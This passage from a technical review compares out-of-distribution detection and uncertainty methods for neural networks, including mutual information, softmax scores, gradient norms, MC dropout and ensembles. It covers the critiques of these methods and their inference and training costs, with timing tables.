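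Results conflict on which measure is better for OOD detection. Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information performed best on all three OOD datasets, whether they used dropout, an ensemble or a Laplace approximation. With the ensemble and SVHN as the OOD dataset, its AUROC was 87.2%, compared with 86.8% for a squared-difference measure and 77.6% for a measure that counts disagreement only when it changes the top class. This comparison doesn't rank mutual information against entropy or MSP.

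The measure that came last there was the best for choosing which images to label next, because a new label can settle disagreement about the top class.

Aldomà and colleagues found mutual information less useful on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% SVHN images. They removed images in order of uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. Mutual information from a five-member ensemble did worst, behind both MSP and the average entropy of the members. Removing misclassified familiar images also raises accuracy in this test, which favours scores that detect errors well, so this result and that of Hofman and colleagues can both be right.

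### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection. A classifier is trained to separate its training classes from each other, so it doesn't have to learn what separates them from everything else. Its softmax indicates which known label fits best, and its features indicate whether an input looks unusual in ways that matter for choosing a label, but neither directly indicates whether the input came from a different distribution.

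They demonstrate the problem with a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its accuracy was 95%, but its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. A detector that measured distance to the training features had an AUROC of 53.7% for dogs, barely above chance.

Last-layer gradient norms have the same limitation. They cannot separate a cat from a dog if both have identical features, regardless of which norm or auxiliary label is used.

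On ImageNet, Li and colleagues show that uncertainty can be high for familiar images and fail to rise for unfamiliar ones. Many familiar photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes the network's predictions uncertain. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Such scores were also close to chance at detecting striped textures, for which the network's confidence was about the same as for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

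Li and colleagues also estimated how much better a detector could do with the same features. They trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest image encoder they tested, the classifier's AUROC against a difficult set of unknown classes was below 95%. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong. A nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better, and the limit does not apply to methods such as GradPCA that can use earlier layers.

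Li and colleagues also apply their argument to ensembles and Bayesian methods. They reason that with unlimited training data, uncertainty about the weights would vanish, so mutual information would be zero everywhere, even for unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer on fixed features, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew.

That experiment doesn't settle the matter for deep ensembles. Enough data can determine a linear layer completely, but deep networks can agree on all the training data and still differ elsewhere. Raina and Schmah's results on digits also showed the opposite trend, with mutual information detecting OOD images better as the training set grew.

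Valdenegro-Toro argues the opposite in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, that model uncertainty should be the leading method for OOD detection because it measures what the model knows. That describes ideal epistemic uncertainty, but disagreement among ensemble members only approximates it.

Some apparent failures in OOD detection come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that included one of the classifier's training classes in the OOD set. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, since a better protocol can fix a labelling error but can't give a classifier features it never learned.

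Aldomà and colleagues accept much of the criticism and propose modelling how likely the input is, alongside the prediction. They acknowledge that accurate density models of images are very hard to build. Li and colleagues doubt that modelling the input is enough. In their example, ID data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the ID data assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability density, although 2 is much more likely to be OOD. The best detector depends on what the OOD inputs look like, and nobody can learn that from ID data alone.

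The argument shows that classifier-based scores aren't guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Many of the scores in earlier sections still detected distant OOD images well, because the features that separate known classes often respond differently to very different images. The argument also implies that better classification doesn't necessarily improve detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of a ResNet-50 and found that average OOD detection first improved and then declined as accuracy on familiar images rose.

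Li and colleagues also ask whether detection is the right goal. A hospital may want a network to read scans from a new machine correctly, rather than flag them. Training on outliers can make a network less accurate on such inputs. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on outlier images, it detected most kinds of unknown class better, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by over 10%.

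A system that needs both error detection and OOD detection can use a separate score for each. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) does this for a classifier of brain recordings. An OOD detector checks whether the recording is familiar, and MSP, recalibrated on familiar data, estimates whether the prediction is correct. The system returns a prediction only if both checks pass.

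## What does each method cost at inference time?

Softmax scores and last-layer gradient norms add almost no compute to an ordinary prediction. MC dropout, ensembles and whole-network gradients can multiply the compute required, by an amount that depends on where dropout is applied and how many gradients the score needs. A system that uses one score to catch errors and another to catch unfamiliar inputs has to compute both.

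### Counting in forward passes

MSP, entropy and energy each need one forward pass through the network and a little arithmetic on its C outputs. MC dropout with T samples needs up to T forward passes. A deep ensemble of M networks needs M forward passes, as well as M training runs and storage for M sets of weights.

A full backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In a layer with m inputs and n outputs, the forward pass takes mn multiplications. The backward pass takes mn multiplications to compute the gradient of the layer's weights and another mn to pass the gradient back to the previous layer. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) gives about 5.4 billion operations for a forward and backward pass through a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, three times the usual figure of 1.8 billion for the forward pass alone.

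ODIN differentiates with respect to the image, so it can skip the weight gradients, and its backward pass takes about one unit. It also runs a forward pass before and after, so the total should be three units. Gu and colleagues measured 3.05 on a DenseNet-101 that processed one image at a time. The table gives their results relative to MSP.

| Detector | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1.00 | 1.00 |
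| Energy | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| ODIN | 3.05 | 2.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.63 | 3.30 |

The compute figure for Gradient Short-Circuit seems higher than necessary. Gradients near the end of the network take little compute, so a good implementation should need only slightly more than one unit.

Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time. *Grad Detect* (2026) uses gradients to detect hallucinations in language models. For a three-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU, the forward pass took 45 ms. The full backward pass took 38 ms, less than half the time expected from its operation count. A GPU that handles one short input may spend much of its time on work other than arithmetic. Comparing the gradients with stored references and running a second model took another 9 ms, for a total of 92 ms. Computing confidence scores added only 2 ms to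 the forward pass.

Stopping the backward pass early saves time. When the same method used only the last five layers, the total fell to 68 ms.

Scores that need a separate gradient for every class take far more compute. With gradients over the whole network, they take about 1 + 2C units for C classes, or 2,001 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Wang and Ji's REGrad repeats the calculation for 100 noisy copies of the input, so with ten classes, a direct implementation over all layers would take 101 × 21 = 2,121 units. Using only the last layer would reduce that to about 101 units, one forward pass each for the input and its copies.

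### Why last-layer norms are nearly free

In the earlier example with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the norm of the last-layer gradient depends on only 3,048 numbers from the forward pass. The last layer already performs 2,048,000 multiplications, so calculating the norm adds very little computation by comparison. Last-layer ExGrad can use the same shortcut instead of running 1,000 backward passes.

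In segmentation, the shortcut also saves memory. For a million pixels with 256 features and 19 classes, the explicit gradients would take 19.5 GB as 32-bit numbers, compared with 1.1 GB for the feature vectors and softmax outputs.

Maag and Riedlinger timed PGN on an Nvidia Quadro P6000. The table gives seconds per Cityscapes frame, with standard deviations across images. The PGN row gives the combined time for both auxiliary labels.

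| Method | WideResNet38 | SEResNeXt50 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.02 ± 0.18 | 1.08 ± 0.04 |
| PGN | 3.05 ± 0.16 | 1.09 ± 0.05 |
| MC dropout, 25 samples | 7.52 ± 0.35 | 2.31 ± 0.10 |

PGN added about 1% to the running time on both networks. The extra 0.03 s on WideResNet38 is much smaller than the standard deviation, so the overhead is small but its exact size is uncertain. The percentage is low partly because these networks are slow. If computing the norms took 0.01 to 0.03 s on a network that needed only 0.1 s per frame, it would add 10% to 30%.

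Maag and Riedlinger did not time an ensemble, but they write that ensembles tend to be slower than MC dropout because their members run only partly in parallel. Running five members one after another would take about 15 s per frame with WideResNet38, twice as long as the 25 dropout samples.

### Why 25 dropout samples cost only 2.5 passes

MC dropout with 25 samples took 7.52 s on WideResNet38, while 25 complete passes would take about 75 s. Subtracting the time for one ordinary pass leaves 4.50 s for the other 24 samples, or 0.19 s each, which is about 6% of the time for that pass. With SEResNeXt50, each further sample took about 5% as long as a pass.

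The most likely explanation is that the dropout layers sit late in the network. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result in every sample, so the software can compute it once and reuse it. If a share f of the work comes after that point, T samples cost

1 + (T − 1)f

With f = 0.06 and T = 25, this gives 2.44 units, close to the measured 2.49. The GPU may also have processed several samples in parallel, or the 3.02 s may include fixed work, such as loading the image, that doesn't need repeating.

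These timings therefore don't apply to a network with dropout throughout, because dropout in the early layers leaves little computation to reuse between passes, and inference time could approach 25 units. Late dropout is also not always an equal substitute for early dropout. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) found that dropout in the encoder, the early part of a depth-estimation network, performed similarly to an ensemble.

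If dropout acts only on the features entering the last layer, sampling may be unnecessary, because the logit variances have an exact formula that takes about as much computation as running the last layer once more. The entropy of the averaged softmax output has no such simple formula.

### Why gradients cost more in object detectors

Riedlinger and colleagues are more cautious about object detectors, proving that gradient features need fewer operations than MC dropout or ensembles, or at worst a similar number. PGN's advantage over sampling looks much larger, mainly because PGN and their method compute different gradients.

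PGN needs no backward pass because it takes only the norm of one loss's gradient in one layer. The box detector needs separate gradients for each predicted box. The main YOLOv3 experiments used two layers and three losses, which makes six gradients per box, or roughly 900 for an image with about 150 boxes. These gradients do not factorise like PGN's because one box's loss can combine candidate boxes at several positions, which makes its gradient a sum of several products.

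Riedlinger and colleagues also compare the operation counts for gradients and dropout sampling. Suppose the last layer applies a 1×1 filter at G positions, with k input and n output channels. Running it again for one dropout sample takes about 2knG operations. Computing the gradient for one box takes about 2kn operations, plus 12nG to find the candidate boxes that overlap it.

For a layer with k = 1,024, n = 255 and a 13×13 grid, one sample takes 88 million operations and the gradient for one box takes about 1 million. The gradients for 150 boxes therefore take slightly fewer operations than two samples. The gradient computation grows with the number of boxes, layers and losses.

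This comparison assumes sampling that reruns only the last layer, which requires the fewest operations. Sampling earlier layers or running a full ensemble requires far more. But samples can run in parallel from the start, while gradients can't be computed until the forward pass finishes.

Riedlinger and colleagues measured the speed of YOLOv3 on the same type of GPU, one image at a time.

| Method | Frames per second | Relative time |
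|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 43.5 | 1.00 |
| Gradients, last layer only | 34.8 | 1.25 |
| MC dropout, 30 samples in parallel | 31.5 | 1.38 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks in sequence | 9.2 | 4.74 |

The ensemble took almost five times as long as one network, as predicted. The dropout samples added little time because dropout came just before the last convolution in each branch. Computing gradients was slightly faster than dropout, but this test used gradients from one layer, while the main accuracy results used two. The test also used hand-derived gradient formulas, which Riedlinger and colleagues found far more efficient than repeating automatic differentiation for each box.

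The number of dropout samples or ensemble members can also be chosen. In tests of error detection on KITTI, increasing the dropout samples from 20 to 40 left AUROC at 97.7%, while increasing the ensemble from three members to eight raised it from 97.5% to 98.1%. A comparison that uses 40 samples when 20 would be enough overstates how much computation dropout needs.

*Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2022) offers another way to get a map of gradients without a backward pass for every pixel. It estimates the uncertainty of a depth map with two forward passes and one backward pass. The second forward pass processes a transformed copy of the image, such as a mirror image, and the loss compares the two predictions. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) explains that the method differentiates with respect to feature maps instead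 of weights. A feature map has values at every location, so one backward pass gives gradients for every location. That pass covers only the decoder, the later part of the network, and the trained model needs no changes.

### Memory, batches and deployment

A forward pass on its own can discard most intermediate results once the next layers have used them, but a backward pass needs them again. This helps explain why ODIN used twice as much memory as MSP in Gu and colleagues' test. If the backward pass stops early, the software only has to keep results from the later layers.

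Some gradient methods also store reference data. GradPCA keeps roughly one direction per class, each with as many entries as the gradient. For a network with 11 million weights and 1,000 classes, storing these directions for all layers would take about 45 GB, which is a strong reason to select only a few layers.

An ensemble's stored weights grow in proportion to the number of members, M. In the 2021 depth study, an MC dropout model took up 56 MB and an 18-member ensemble about 1 GB. Memory use at inference can grow more slowly, because the members can run one at a time. In *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a five-member ensemble peaked at 0.79 GB of GPU memory, compared with 0.70 GB for a single network. Running the members in parallel would save time but use more memory, and the same is true of dropout samples.

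Whole-network gradient norms are harder to compute for a batch of images. When a GPU processes 32 images together, one ordinary backward pass gives the sum of their weight gradients, but a detector needs a separate norm for each image. Special software can compute per-image gradients, using more memory or time. Last-layer norms avoid the problem because they need no backward pass. ODIN also avoids it because it takes gradients with respect to the pixels, which are separate for each image.

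Inference engines such as TensorRT run only forward passes, so they can't compute a score that needs automatic differentiation. GradNorm and PGN can still run as a few extra operations at the end of the network if the engine outputs the features as well as the logits. Exporting a network for inference usually removes its dropout layers, which MC dropout needs.

### Training costs

Softmax scores, GradNorm and PGN work on an existing network without retraining. MC dropout does too if the network already has dropout layers. If it doesn't, engineers can insert dropout at test time, as in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026), but the Bayesian interpretation no longer applies. A deep ensemble needs more than one trained network.

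Whether dropout or an ensemble needs less computation overall depends on how often the system makes predictions. *neuralGAM* (2025), which describes a software package for additive neural networks, compares dropout using one training run and 150 prediction passes with an ensemble using ten of each. The paper concludes that dropout usually needs less computation because training takes much longer than prediction.

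That conclusion can reverse for a system that runs continuously. Zamyatin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 75 rounds on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. At three units per image, one training run takes about 11 million units, so training a five-member ensemble takes 45 million more than training a single network. If 25 dropout samples each need a full pass, dropout uses 20 more units per image than the ensemble. The ensemble's extra training compute is then offset after 2.25 million images, or about 21 hours of video at 30 frames per second. Late dropout uses only 2.5 units per image, compared with the ensemble's five, so the ensemble always uses more compute in total.

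### Cheaper ensembles

BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing one weight matrix W among its members. Each member multiplies W, entry by entry, by the outer product of its own two short vectors. For four members and a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this takes 266,240 parameters instead of 1,048,576.

Zamyatin and colleagues compared the costs on a ResNet-18, using four members or four dropout passes. The times include evaluation.

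| Method | Parameters (millions) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.17 | 15 |
| MC dropout | 11.17 | 18 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 | 61 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.71 | 75 |

BatchEnsemble runs all four members in a single batched pass at test time, but the batch contains four copies of the input, so the pass takes about four times as much arithmetic as a pass with one copy. The method needed almost no extra parameters, but it saved only 14 minutes of training because every member processed every training image. Giving each member a quarter of every batch would be faster, but each member would train on less data.

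BatchEnsemble saved memory, but its members were less diverse than those of the deep ensemble. On SVHN images, the average mutual information was 0.010 for BatchEnsemble and 0.277 for the deep ensemble, and BatchEnsemble was no better than a single network at detecting these images as out-of-distribution. Zamyatin and colleagues trained smaller networks for less time than in the original BatchEnsemble experiments, and suggest that scale largely explains the better results in those experiments.

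Packed-Ensembles reduce computation as well as memory. They place several narrower networks side by side inside one and run them all in a single pass. Lafage and colleagues tested a version with about as many parameters as a single network, or a quarter of a four-member ensemble's. In convolutional layers, the number of multiplications falls along with the parameters, so the pass should take about one unit of computation. On the MUAD driving scenes, this version's OOD detection was between the single network's and the full ensemble's. On ImageNet, it was worse than the single network's.

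Another option is to share most of the network among several final parts, or heads. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) does this for depth estimation, with heads that start from different random weights. Inference with M heads takes 1 + (M − 1)f times the compute of a single-head network, where f is now the share of that network's compute used by its head. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points to last-layer ensembles as a lighter alternative for the same reason. However, the heads receive identical features, so information missing from those features cannot make their predictions differ.

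Distillation trains one new network to imitate an ensemble. This reduces inference compute to about one unit but requires M + 1 training runs. If the new network learns only the ensemble's average prediction, it loses the disagreement between members and so can't provide the mutual information.

### Costs and requirements compared

The table gives the approximate compute per input, measured in forward passes. For late dropout and shared networks, f is the fraction of a forward pass's computation that each extra sample or head repeats.

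| Method | Inference cost | Sets of weights | Training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy, energy | 1 | 1 | None extra | Logits or softmax output |
| GradNorm, last-layer ExGrad, PGN | Just over 1 | 1 | None extra | Access to last-layer features |
| ODIN | 3 | 1 | None extra | Backward pass to the image |
| Whole-network gradient, one label | Up to 3 | 1 | None extra | Backward pass |
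| Whole-network gradient, every class | 1 + 2C | 1 | None extra | C backward passes |
| MC dropout throughout the network | Up to T | 1 | With dropout, ideally | Dropout active at test time |
| MC dropout in late layers | 1 + (T − 1)f | 1 | With dropout, ideally | Reuse of earlier features |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M runs | None |
| Shared network with M heads | 1 + (M − 1)f | 1, plus extra heads | Trains all heads | Reuse of shared features |
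| BatchEnsemble | About M, in one batch | Just over 1 | One run, up to about M times as long | Modified layers |
| Packed-Ensembles, single-network size | About 1 | About 1 | One run | Modified layers |
| Distilled ensemble | About 1 | 1 | M + 1 runs | A trained ensemble to imitate |
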